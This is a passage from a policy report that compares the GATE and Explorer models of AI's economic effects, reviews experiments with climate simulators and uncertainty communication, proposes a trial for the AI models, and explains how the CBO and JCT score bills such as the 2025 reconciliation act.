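The samples differ as well. The medians include everyone who answered a given question, while the 8.6% covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five. The survey randomly assigned each person to questions about either 2027 or 2030, and only the 2030 answers counted. If the split was even, roughly 5,500 people were asked about 2030, and about two in five of them answered "not sure" at least once and so were left out. Those who answered all five may have different views from those who didn't.

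### One set of beliefs in both models

Suppose someone believes that by 2030 AI will do 30% of all work on its own, and that the people it replaces will find other work at once. The Explorer accepts the 30% almost directly, since it matches the extreme scenario's total. GATE has no dial for it, because the share of tasks AI does is a result of the planner's investment. GATE's production equations still show what 30% would mean. With the default settings they reduce to a short formula:

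output compared with no AI = 1 ÷ [f × n^−0.65 + (1 − f)^1.65]

Here f is the share of tasks that AI does, n is the number of AI workers for each person who used to do them, and ordinary capital stays fixed. The table compares these results with those from the Explorer's closed-form solution, using the extreme scenario's 55% cost saving each time AI does a task.

| Model | Further assumption | Output above the no-AI level |
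|---|---|---|
| GATE | Unlimited AI workers | 80% |
| GATE | Ten AI workers for each person replaced | 61% |
| GATE | One AI worker for each person replaced | 17% |
| GATE | Unlimited AI workers, and the Explorer's elasticity of 0.5 | 59% |
| GATE | Unlimited AI workers, and displaced people never move | 43% |
| Explorer | AI's work costs nothing, no new capital | 44% |
| Explorer | AI saves 55%, no new capital | 3% |
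| Explorer | AI saves 55%, capital grows as in the paper | 46% |

The elasticity of substitution, the most obvious parameter that the models set differently, explains only part of the gap. Using the Explorer's value in GATE lowers GATE's figure from 80% to 59%. The models' assumptions about the supply of AI labour matter more. In GATE, AI workers run on their own stock of chips, and the planner can keep adding chips without taking buildings or machines from the rest of the economy. The Explorer has only one kind of capital. If nobody builds more of it, AI has to use machines that were doing other work, and a 55% saving on 30% of the economy's work raises output by only 3%. Most of the Explorer's 46% comes from new capital.

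The models also differ in how quickly they assume displaced people move to other work. GATE's default is that they move at once, and its only alternative is that they never move. The Explorer assumes a speed in between. With the extreme scenario's settings and instant moves, the Explorer's closed-form solution gives a GDP gain of 43%. The published figure, which assumes that wages adjust slowly and job searches take time, is 32.4%.

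Adoption may matter more than either. In the Explorer, a user can assume that AI will be able to do half of all tasks but that firms will use it only 60% of the time, which gives the 30% above. GATE has no setting for slow adoption. Once AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, the planner uses it. AI that can do half of all tasks therefore does half of them, and the formula with unlimited AI workers gives an economy more than three times as large. Many economists expect AI to be very capable and firms to adopt it very slowly, and they cannot represent that view in GATE.

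GATE can represent some views that the Explorer cannot. Someone who thinks that a fall in AI investment would stall progress can show this in GATE by making investors less certain. In the Explorer, they can only lower their guess about what AI will do, because progress there does not depend on money. Someone who expects AI to take over physical work is also limited by the Explorer's maximum of 62.4%, while GATE allows up to 100%.

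At the same level of automation, the models' growth rates are closer than their headline results suggest. GATE's growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and the Explorer's extreme scenario reaches 15.4% when AI does 30% of all work. The models differ more on when AI could reach that level, and why. In GATE it happens within a few years because the model's planner spends a fifth or more of world output on AI. In the Explorer it happens by 2030 if the user chooses that assumption.

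Penn Wharton's projection, described earlier, uses a simpler method and gives a result far from those of both models. Arnon expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035, slightly less than the Explorer's modest scenario reaches by 2030. Korinek and colleagues nevertheless list a 2025 Penn Wharton projection, by Arnon and Kent Smetters, among the estimates comparable to their substantial scenario. That list is not a reliable guide to the middle of professional opinion.

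### What each model leaves out

| | GATE | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Users can imitate a research subsidy; no taxes on income, benefits or retraining | None |
| Spending and recessions | None; the planner always puts all output to use | None; layoffs do not reduce spending |
| Robots | Treats physical tasks like any others, with no robots needed | AI never does physical work |
| Individual workers | One typical household, and no wages | Two groups, with one wage in each |
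| Technology other than AI | Stands still | Grows at its usual pace, and AI speeds it up slightly |

Some of these gaps bias the results in a known direction. GATE holds other technology fixed, which makes its growth figures too low, but it also leaves out the robots that many physical tasks would need, which makes them too high. The Explorer assumes AI does no physical work, so if robots improved quickly by 2030, output would be higher than in its results, and pay would be lower in the jobs that look safest there.

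The missing link between jobs and spending matters most in the extreme scenario. When nearly one in eight workers has no job, families buy less, and firms that sell to them cut jobs too. Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot produce this spiral. So the 11.9% unemployment figure is probably too low given the scenario's own assumptions, at least without government help. The Explorer also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would push unemployment down.

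In the Explorer, a laid-off accountant who eventually becomes an electrician earns a full electrician's wage from the first day. Real displaced workers usually take pay cuts of 10 to 20%, mostly when they change occupation, according to studies that Korinek and colleagues cite. Since the model does not follow individuals, it cannot show who stays poorer for years, which a legislator designing support for displaced workers would want to know.

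GATE has less to offer that legislator, because it has no wages or prices and so cannot show who gains and who loses. It suits questions about AI development itself. *GATE* suggests that researchers could impose a limit on the size of training runs, or a tax on chips, and see how much later automation arrives. In a separate calculation for the Explorer's extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' lost income. The calculation leaves open how a government would raise or distribute the money, and visitors to the page cannot test the options there.

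### What outsiders can inspect

| | GATE | Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper with the equations | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for the defaults | Yes, one by one in the documentation | Yes, with a source or "scenario assumption" for each |
| Interactive page | Yes | Yes |
| Survey questions and coding rules | Not applicable | Yes |
| Code | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Licence to alter and republish | None mentioned | None mentioned |

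Neither model meets the definition of fully open. Both are well documented, but the Explorer's documentation allows more checking. Its core has an exact solution that anyone can put in a spreadsheet. Entering the substantial scenario gives a 4.6% rise in the price of capital and a labour share of 56.1%, matching the published figures. The job market is harder to reproduce, but Korinek and colleagues print all 44 equations in the order the computer solves them each month, so a competent programmer could rebuild the model from the paper.

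GATE is harder to rebuild. Its results depend on how a computer searches for the planner's best plan over many years, and Epoch AI warns that the search sometimes fails. The formula used above covers one step of the calculation and gives no result for 2027. To check the 23%, an outsider would have to write a program that solves the whole problem. If the answers differed, the outsider could not easily tell which program was wrong, but could find out quickly with Epoch AI's code. A sensitivity analysis showing which parameters drive the results would help ordinary users most, but the documentation lists it as a future plan.

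## Experiments with simulators and uncertain numbers

A skilled programmer could rebuild the Explorer from its paper, but it takes experiments on users to learn whether ten minutes on the page helps a citizen think more clearly. Researchers have done many of the relevant experiments with climate simulators, which work much like the AI pages in that a user changes some settings and a model immediately recalculates the projected future.

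The management school MIT Sloan and the think tank Climate Interactive built two climate simulators. C-ROADS estimates the temperatures and sea levels up to 2100 that would result from countries' emissions pledges. En-ROADS does the same for policies, such as a carbon price or subsidies for renewable energy. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026) lists 74 publications, but many of them use the models or describe teaching with them without testing what users learn.

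### What players do

World Climate is a mock United Nations negotiation built around C-ROADS that lasts one and a half to three hours. A facilitator plays the UN Secretary-General and divides the room into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. Each delegation reads a two-page memo about its interests, then decides when its emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall and how fast, how much it will do to protect or plant forests, and how much money it will give to or ask from a climate fund. After a round of speeches, the facilitator types the pledges into C-ROADS, which shows the result in about a second.

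The first round always falls short of the target of keeping warming below 2°C, and often leads to about 3.3°C. The facilitator explains why by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The water is the carbon dioxide in the air, the tap is emissions, and the drain is what forests and oceans absorb. The tap currently runs about twice as fast as the drain, so the level keeps rising even if people turn the tap down a little. Many well-educated adults wrongly think that holding emissions steady would hold the concentration steady. After this explanation, the delegations negotiate again.

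The bathtub question is useful because it has a right answer that doesn't depend on politics. It tests whether a user understands a mechanism, much as the earlier question about AI working alone or alongside people does for Anthropic's model.

### Before and after a session

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers to both surveys. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two questions with a right answer, the score is the share of people who got it right.

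| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Answering the bathtub question correctly | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing the likely effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Feeling that the problem is urgent | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feeling hopeful | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intending to do something about it | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

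The effect size divides the change by how much people's scores vary, so that researchers can compare measures with different scales. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.3 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so all the gains in the table are small or close to it. The bathtub result is the most encouraging, because the question is hard and the share of correct answers rose by half. But half of the players still got it wrong within days of a session that had explained it.

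The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much scores would have risen after an ordinary lecture, or just from answering the same questions a second time. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions, and some players may have given the answers they thought the team wanted. More than half of the participants had chosen to attend a climate event or course. This self-selection seems the least serious problem, since students whose unrelated courses required them to take part gained about as much.

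Rooney-Varga and colleagues also report much larger effects, up to 0.86, among the third of participants who started with the lowest scores. They attribute the contrast to a ceiling, since people who already score near the maximum have little room to rise. But chance variation explains the numbers at least as well. People's answers vary a little from day to day, so a group picked for its low scores contains many people who happened to answer lower than usual, and they will tend to score higher the next time whatever happens in between. On urgency, the lowest third rose by 0.10 and the highest third fell by 0.01. The midpoint of those changes, 0.045, is close to the average gain of 0.05, as we would expect if everybody gained about the same and the rest was chance.

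The comparison by political view holds up better, because the survey asked about political views in a separate question. Among American participants who opposed government regulation of markets, the share who answered the bathtub question correctly rose from 30% to 52%. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 50% to 64%. Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe the two groups as statistically indistinguishable afterwards, but they used a very strict threshold because they had run 104 tests. The remaining 12-point gap is significant by the ordinary standard. The session seems to have narrowed the political divide on a factual question without closing it. Even a partial narrowing would be valuable for AI, where opinions are also starting to divide along party lines in some countries.

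People who felt more urgency or hope after a session also tended to be keener to learn more and to act, while people who gained only knowledge did not. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that simulators improve reasoning, but encouraging for campaigners, since it suggests that a shared experience can motivate people whom facts alone do not. A public model of AI, though, has no agreed level of alarm to aim for. If users of the Explorer left more worried about unemployment, that would be an improvement only if they had been too calm before, and economists disagree about how much worry is warranted.

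In a later, longer study, *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) followed 1,246 participants in a similar role-play with En-ROADS. They report gains in knowledge and engagement that lasted six months and led to real-world action. Their summary mentions no comparison group, and news, courses or heat waves could also have changed people's minds over six months. The simulator's developers also took part in the research. In *New Study*, Climate Interactive thanks its own executive director among the researchers.

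### Random assignment

The role-plays combine a model with a facilitator, a debate and an afternoon among friends, but a visitor to an AI page has only the model. The most useful experiment for this report's question is therefore one that removed the role-play.

The experiment took place online with 249 students of the University of Hagen, a German distance-learning university. The researchers assigned the students at random to four groups and gave each student eight minutes to find a way to limit warming to 1.5°C. The first group explored En-ROADS freely, the second explored it with some information about the settings, and the third followed step-by-step instructions. The fourth, the control group, did not use the model but studied two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution. Because the control group saw the same content, any difference between it and the other groups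 came mainly from using the model.

Using the simulator did change which policies people thought would work. Compared with the control group, users rated fuel taxes, renewable subsidies and energy efficiency as less effective, and a carbon price and new zero-carbon technology as more effective. The ratings differed significantly for seven of nine factors, though none by a wide margin, and no single result would remain significant under the kind of strict correction that Rooney-Varga and colleagues applied. Still, chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one of every twenty comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain seven out of nine.

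The change did not extend to the students' opinions of real policies. The groups gave similar ratings to nine proposals from the 2021 Glasgow climate summit and the German government's coalition agreement, and they did not differ in urgency, concern or motivation. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.43 or more, so it could have missed gains as large as those in World Climate.

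The largest effect was on confidence. Users were much more likely than the control group to agree that tools like En-ROADS help them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones, and group assignment accounted for a fifth of the variation in students' answers. Part of this difference arose because the control group was judging a tool it had not used. But users felt better able to judge policies while judging actual proposals no differently, which is a bad sign for a public tool. If an economic model of AI had the same effect, citizens would trust their opinion of a retraining bill more after using it, though that opinion would be no better.

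Users were also more likely to pick carbon removal as the factor that would matter most by 2100. The researchers consider this a false belief, because current technology removes very little carbon and uses a lot of energy. They guess that people saw one policy after another barely change the temperature and placed their hopes in something else. The same could happen on an AI page. Someone who finds that no setting on the Explorer restores office workers' lost pay may conclude that a universal basic income would, though the page has no setting for it and so offers no evidence about its effect.

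The experiment also offers some evidence about how much help visitors need. Confidence rose most among students who had some information about the settings and explored freely. Earlier research on web simulations for teaching statistics found that many people study the screen closely but change nothing unless told to. If visitors to AI pages behave the same way, many of them will see only the results of the default settings.

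*Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions* (Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of 2tonnes, a three-hour workshop that hundreds of French universities run. Students work out their own carbon footprint, then choose actions over eight rounds, some alone and some as a group playing the government, while a simulator shows how much each choice cuts emissions. The goal is to get emissions below two tonnes per person by 2050.

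The workshop was compulsory, so Bradley and colleagues could not withhold it from anyone and randomised the timing of the survey instead. The study covered 167 workshops with 1,845 students. In half of the workshops, students answered the questions just before the session, and in the other half just after it. This adds no expense and makes the two groups comparable, although 22% of students in the "after" group were absent or did not finish the survey, compared with 16% in the "before" group.

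Support for three demanding policies rose by about seven percentage points each, from starting levels of 34% for a tax that would double the price of beef, 55% for a ban on short flights, and 36% for a meat-free canteen. The effect size was 0.16, which is large for this kind of research, since most attempts to inform people about policy have effects of 0.02 to 0.10. Nearly all of the change was associated with a stronger belief that the policies would work. Students did not give more of a possible €100 lottery prize to a climate charity, and may have given slightly less.

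The link between belief and support is the closest these studies come to showing that people reasoned better. People who learn that a beef tax cuts emissions by more than they thought, and then like it more, are using the information sensibly. But Bradley and colleagues did not randomise belief, so they can't rule out that the workshop made students like the policies first and think them effective afterwards. They also couldn't tell whether the simulator or the discussion was responsible.

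The six-week follow-up is much weaker evidence than the main result. Only 330 students answered, and they were more left-wing, flew less and ate less meat than the rest. By then the control group had also taken the workshop, so there was no untreated group for comparison. The estimated effect on support for the beef tax was 20 to 22 points, three times the effect measured on the day of the workshop. An effect is unlikely to triple on its own, so the increase more likely reflects who answered the survey.

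Neither trial tested whether a simulator works better than a good written explanation of the same facts. Brudermann, Thaller and colleagues (2023) planned a study of this question in *Simulations, perceived climate policy effectiveness and policy acceptance*. They expected simulation to work better, partly because an earlier review of many studies had found that simulations help university students learn complex skills. Some of the group published a comparison of simulation and text in 2026. Text is the right comparison because a legislator's realistic alternative to an interactive model of AI is a briefing paper.

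### Policymakers who used a simulator

There is less evidence on legislators. *The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* compares the tweets of 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS with those of 447 who had not, about 1.7 million tweets in all. Users tweeted more about the urgency and scale of climate change, and more about the policies that are most effective in En-ROADS.

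The researchers did not assign policymakers to sessions at random, and those who agreed to attend already tended to tweet more about climate. They adjusted for this by comparing each policymaker with their own record and removing the general trend in each month. The increase in tweets about urgency remained after these adjustments, but the researchers do not report the same for tweets about effective policies, which would be better evidence of learning from the model. The adjustments also can't account for a senator whose interest in climate was already growing, and who therefore both accepted the invitation and began to tweet more.

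Tweeting also takes little effort. A legislator can tweet about the scale of a problem and still vote exactly as before, so this outcome is far from the changed bill that would matter for AI.

### Do people accept an uncertain number?

All of these studies showed people a model's answer as a single line on a graph. Saltelli and Manski both want modellers to report how uncertain such answers are, but officials tend to resist because they expect that people will trust them less if they give a range.

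Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a number less in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some people read a number on its own, others read it with a range, and others with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and most of the fall came from the verbal warnings. So a budget office that printed a low and a high estimate would probably lose little public trust, and it should print those figures instead of writing that its estimate is "subject to uncertainty".

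The result applies only partly to AI. The experiments dealt with facts about the present or recent past, such as the rate of immigration, where the range is fairly narrow. The Explorer's highest figure for the gain in GDP is twenty times its lowest. Readers may well ignore a range that wide, or pick whichever end suits them.

In *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, aid workers and researchers what they believed before and after seeing the results of evaluations of development programmes. People changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was.

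An invented example shows the effect of that second mistake. Suppose a legislator thinks a retraining programme raises employment among its participants by 2 percentage points, and a new study puts the figure at 6. If the study is as reliable as the legislator's own guess, the sensible belief is halfway, at 4. If its margin of error is twice as wide, the study should get only a fifth of the weight, and the sensible belief is 2.8. Someone who ignores the margin moves to 4 in both cases. Printing a range does no harm, but a legislator who reads it correctly may still ignore it.

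### A trial for the AI models

None of the studies above tested a model of AI's economic effects. Researchers could do so in an online trial with ordinary adults, using the Explorer or a similar tool and drawing on the climate studies for the design. They would randomly assign people to one of four ten-minute activities.

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Written report | Read a summary of the model with screenshots of its scenarios |
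| Free page | Use the interactive page with no help |
| Guided page | Use the page with three short tasks: predict a result, move the dial, compare |
| Unrelated article | Read about something else |

The written report would be the baseline for the other three. If the free page did no better than the report, its interactivity would not have helped.

The main outcome would be whether people can predict the model's results for settings they have not tried. One question could ask how productivity changes if people use AI half as often but each use saves twice as much (it barely changes). Another could be the earlier question of what happens to wages when AI works alone instead of helping people.

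A second outcome would test how people handle evidence. Everyone would first say how often they expect workers to use AI on the tasks it can help with, and how much they expect the economy to grow. The researchers would then ask them to suppose that a reliable survey had found that workers use AI 10% of the time on those tasks. Those who had guessed 40% should cut their growth forecast a good deal, while those who had guessed 10% should not change it. This scores each person against their own starting assumptions, so the researchers don't need to know what AI will do.

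After the Hagen result, the researchers should also ask people how sure they are of each answer, since a page does harm if it raises confidence faster than accuracy. They should randomise the defaults too. If visitors who start from the extreme scenario leave with much higher forecasts than those who start from the modest one, their forecasts mostly reflect the choices of whoever built the page.

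The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the trial should be able to find. A ten-minute page is unlikely to do more than a two-hour role-play, so an effect size of 0.2, the smallest gain in the World Climate table, is a reasonable target. With three comparisons against the written report, a 5% risk of any false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the standard formula gives

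people per group = 2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 520

or about 2,100 in all. If half of them answered a second survey six weeks later, the trial would have to start with about 4,200. That is well under half the size of the survey that Morning Consult ran for the Explorer. The researchers would need to pay people properly for the second survey, and keep the unrelated-article group away from the page until it was over.

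Testing whether the page works equally well for people on the left and the right would take about four times as many participants, roughly 17,000, because it means estimating the difference between two effects. Claims that a simulator "works across the political divide" usually rest on far smaller samples. Bradley and colleagues, with 1,845 students, could detect differences between subgroups only if they were at least 9 or 10 points, which is more than the whole effect of their workshop.

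There are too few legislators for any of these experiments. But a project that offers them sessions could use the French method of drawing lots for the dates, then compare the early group with those still waiting. With 140 volunteers, the number of policymakers in the Twitter study, each group would have 70 people, and the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or larger. Researchers would do better to include legislative staff, who are more numerous and do much of the drafting. They could also give both groups the same draft bill on displaced workers and ask them to amend it.

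## The US Congress's official scorekeepers

A bill on displaced workers would usually get an official cost estimate before Congress voted on it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills that committees approve, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimate how much money tax changes would raise or lose. An estimate of a bill's effect on the government budget is called its score. CBO would score a retraining programme, and JCT would score a tax on computing power. CBO has published some of its models, while JCT keeps its own closed. Budget rules make both offices' numbers hard to ignore. No public model of AI has that kind of influence yet, but the way legislators treat these scores suggests how they might treat one that did.

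### From bill text to estimate

A score compares the baseline with a projection that includes the bill. Under a 1985 law, CBO's baseline assumes that current law continues, with several large exceptions. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), a set of replies to members of the House, estimates their effects over ten years. CBO must assume that most programmes costing over $50 million a year continue after they expire, which adds $1.8 trillion of spending. It must also assume that Social Security and the highway fund keep paying in full after their reserves run out, which adds $1.7 trillion, and that certain expiring taxes continue, which brings in $0.4 trillion. Together, the exceptions add $3.1 trillion to the projected deficit. If Congress renewed food stamps unchanged, the score against this baseline would be zero, although the renewal accounts for $1.1 trillion of spending.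 CBO usually reports the cost both with and without the assumption that the programme continues.

The analysts then work out what the bill's text would change. One section of the reconciliation act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, ends health insurance subsidies for several groups of immigrants, including refugees and people with pending asylum claims. CBO used government records to count the people in those groups. It excluded those who would have been ineligible anyway because of their income or other circumstances, and estimated how many of the rest would have signed up, assuming a lower rate than for similar people born in the United States. It concluded that about 800,000 fewer people would have subsidised coverage in an average year, plus 200,000 fewer in a smaller programme, and that federal spending would fall by $69.8 billion over ten years, or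 about $7,000 per person for each year of coverage. Anyone who wanted to argue for a different sign-up rate would first need to know the one CBO used.

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 makes JCT's estimates the official ones for taxes, and CBO uses them in its own scores (CBO, 2025). Both offices' conventional scores allow for changes in behaviour, but hold the size of the economy fixed and leave out interest on any extra debt. A dynamic score includes a bill's effect on the economy and the resulting changes in tax revenue, spending and interest rates. House rules require a dynamic score for major bills where practicable.

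In a working paper on the 2025 act, CBO (2026) describes how it makes a dynamic estimate. Analysts first estimate how much extra spending the law causes directly. They assume that households unable to borrow or save spend all of a tax cut in the year they receive it, while other households spend two cents of each dollar added to their lifetime income. They then apply a multiplier to that spending to estimate the effect on output. In the central estimate, $10 billion of extra demand raises output by $11.5 billion over the first year, with a range from $3.8 billion to $19 billion. By the end of the second year, the central estimate of the total falls to $5 billion, mainly because CBO expects the Federal Reserve to counteract the extra demand.

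For later years CBO uses a different model, in which output depends on how much people work and invest. It blends the two during the transition, giving the short-term model a weight of 75% in 2027, 50% in 2028 and 25% in 2029. These weights look reasonable, and an outsider could easily use the code to test others.

### How a score binds a bill

Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress* describes the main way around this, reconciliation, which is open to bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Budget Reconciliation Measures Enacted into Law Since 1980* (2025) lists 24 laws that Congress passed this way. The budget resolution that starts the process limits how much committees may add to the deficit, and under Senate rules any senator can object to a part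 of the bill that would raise deficits after the budget period ends.

In June 2025 Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked CBO whether the tax title of the bill broke these limits. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) projects that the title would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits by 2034, against a limit of $1.5 trillion, and would keep adding to them after that. But two footnotes report that, against the baseline the Senate was using to enforce its rules, the same title would cut deficits by $0.3 trillion and would not raise them after 2034.

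The Senate's baseline differed because the budget resolution let the committee's Republican chairman treat the expiring 2017 tax cuts as permanent. JCT estimated the cost of extending 26 of them, and that cost went into the baseline instead of the bill. This changed the score by $3.8 trillion, though the title and the economic model stayed the same. A chairman with the same power over an AI bill could make benefits for displaced workers look cheap by choosing a baseline in which AI displaces few people.

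Another rule, the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, applies after a bill becomes law. The White House budget office averages the deficit effects of new laws over five and ten years, generally using its own estimates, and the larger of the two averages sets the size of automatic spending cuts (CBO, 2025). Congress can cancel the cuts by erasing the tally of these effects. Representative Andrew Clyde, who compared this to shredding a credit card bill, complained to CBO that Congress does it often.

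The limits may still have had some effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, calculates in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* that the 2025 law contained about $5.9 trillion of tax cuts and new spending and $2.5 trillion of offsetting savings. Some members of Congress wanted those savings for their own sake, so the rules cannot explain all of them.

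### One law, several prices

Most newspapers reported that the final law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) breaks this down into $4.5 trillion less revenue and $1.1 trillion less spending. The table uses CRFB's summary to show how the total grows as CBO's estimates include interest and then the law's effects on the wider economy. Amounts are in trillions of dollars, and a minus sign means a smaller deficit.

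| | 2025–2034 | 2026–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Lower spending | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Interest on the extra debt | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| **Conventional total, with interest** | **4.1** | **4.5** |
| Effects of a larger economy | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Effects of higher interest rates | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| **Dynamic total** | **4.2** | **4.7** |

Dynamic scoring changed the law's estimated ten-year cost by only about 3%, because two larger effects nearly cancel. CBO expects the law to make the economy 0.7% bigger on average, which would raise tax revenue, but also to raise the interest the government pays on all its debt. If the effect of higher interest rates were about a third smaller, the dynamic cost estimate would be lower than the conventional one. Other modellers disagreed about the relative size of these two effects.

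| Who made the estimate | What economic effects add to the law's cost through 2034 |
|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | −$2.1 trillion |
| Tax Foundation | −$1 trillion |
| Tax Policy Center | +$0.1 trillion |
| CBO | +$0.125 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (without interest) | +$0.42 trillion |
| Budget Lab at Yale | +$1.6 trillion |

CRFB traces the Tax Foundation's figure to a single assumption, that extra government debt doesn't raise interest rates or slow growth. A reader who knows that can judge the figure without running a model. CRFB offers no such explanation for the White House's figure, which it calls far outside the mainstream.

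Debate in Congress focused mostly on the bill's total cost. CBO published its dynamic estimate of the House version on 17 June 2025, nearly four weeks after the House had passed the bill. Fortune (2025) put the cost at $2.8 trillion. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, put it at $3.3 trillion in *Boyle Statement on CBO's Dynamic Score of Trump's Big Beautiful Betrayal* (2025), and CRFB put it at $3.4 trillion in *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*. All three figures come from the same analysis and differ mainly in whether they include interest on the bill's own borrowing. Boyle said the score would disappoint "every Republican who hoped tax breaks for billionaires would magically pay for themselves". Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other Republicans dismissed CBO's work.

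Five months later, the Republican majority on the House Budget Committee was quoting CBO with approval. Its account of an oversight hearing, *Top Moments* (2025), features CBO's estimate that the law lowers health insurance premiums, alongside calls for an independent audit of the office. Members on both sides treated CBO as an authority when its estimates supported their position.

Scores may influence bills more in private than these exchanges suggest. CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports that its director, Phillip Swagel, met with more than a hundred members during 2025, and that days before the House vote the office explained at length the bill's effects on debt, the economy and Medicaid. Those conversations may have changed some provisions, but the published record doesn't show which. The clearest case in 2025 of a change that made a score acceptable was the change to the Senate's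 baseline.

### How accurate the scorekeepers are

Every year, CBO compares its baseline projections with what happened. For 2024, its projections were 1% too low for revenue and 6% too low for spending, so the deficit was around $300 billion (1.1% of GDP) larger than projected. That is about its usual error in projecting the next year's deficit, though the spending error was larger than average and the revenue error smaller.

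The office has also compared its economic forecasts since 1976 with those of the administration and private forecasters. It lists the main causes of error as recessions and recoveries, changes in productivity trends, oil prices, the long fall in interest rates, the fall in workers' share of income, data revisions and the pandemic. The public models of AI's economic effects are meant to project two of these, productivity and workers' share of income. CBO's good record in ordinary years is weak evidence that it or anyone else would foresee a large AI effect, though its latest projections already assume some extra productivity from AI.

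Checking the score of a single bill is harder. In 2022 Congress gave the tax service more money for enforcement, and CBO expected this to bring in $7.1 billion by the end of 2024. The Treasury later announced $1.3 billion in revenue, and Representative Clyde called the gap a serious error. CBO replied that the $1.3 billion covered only certain projects and that the tax service had never tracked the rest. CBO also said it had lowered its projection in February 2024, partly because hiring was slow. The size of the error is unknown because nobody recorded how much the extra money brought in overall.

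The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, gives a cleaner test because CBO projected something that officials count. It expected 21 million people to buy cover through the new insurance exchanges by 2016, and 12.7 million did. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, blames the gap on an assumption that the penalty for going without insurance would push many people to enrol. It says CBO kept that assumption in 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal the law and the office projected a steep rise in the number of uninsured. This is the strongest case for open models in CBO's history, because with the code, a critic of the repeal estimate could have weakened the assumed effect of the penalty, rerun the estimate and shown Congress how much of the rise depended on it.

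CBO describes its projections as the middle of a range of likely outcomes. For economic growth and the deficit, it has sometimes published a range that, based on its past errors, has a two-thirds chance of containing the actual outcome. It generally doesn't publish ranges for bills. If a bill is especially uncertain, CBO explains the reasons in words in the cost estimate, and the National Taxpayers Union notes that a summary now appears on the front page. Representative Lloyd Smucker asked why CBO doesn't label its confidence high, moderate or low, as intelligence agencies do. CBO answered that quantifying uncertainty would substantially delay estimates that committees need, and that there is less data on the spread of outcomes than on averages.

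The delay is a fair reason, but it leaves CBO relying on verbal warnings, which reduced trust more than ranges did in experiments by Van der Bles and colleagues. The office can produce ranges when it has time, and in January 2026 it promised one by late spring for a bill on Medicare drug prices.

### From six models to 25 repositories

By the autumn of 2025, CBO had posted six models in about five years on the code-sharing website GitHub. At a hearing in November, members asked Swagel why there were so few. He cited the work of scoring the reconciliation act and promised more models in 2026. Between 17 and 24 February 2026, the office released code for ten more models, and by April it had 25 repositories, or folders of code and data.

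The number of repositories makes the change look larger than it was, because some contain only routines for cleaning Medicare and Medicaid data. The ten models are also narrow. One projects the balances of the Social Security trust funds, another projects sales from the national oil reserve, and a third deals with delays in Navy ship maintenance. The most important is probably the tariff model. CBO (2026), in its annual budget outlook, estimates that higher tariffs reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years. Outsiders can now examine how CBO projects the tariffs' direct effect on the budget. However, the $3.0 trillion also includes effects on the economy and on interest, which come from other models.

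CBO also offers simple tools, much like the AI pages, for people who don't write code. One lets users see how the 2025 act affects households at different income levels, and another calculates the interest on a change in spending or revenue.

*A Good Start*, part of a series that criticises both offices, credits CBO with real progress but notes that its releases are pieces of a larger system. Outsiders cannot yet trace an estimate from these pieces to a final score. JCT has released nothing comparable, although it is mostly responsible for the revenue estimates. Those estimates covered roughly four fifths of the 2025 act's direct effects on the budget, which were $4.5 trillion in lost revenue and $1.1 trillion in lower spending. A bill to tax AI companies or computing power would also depend on JCT's closed models.

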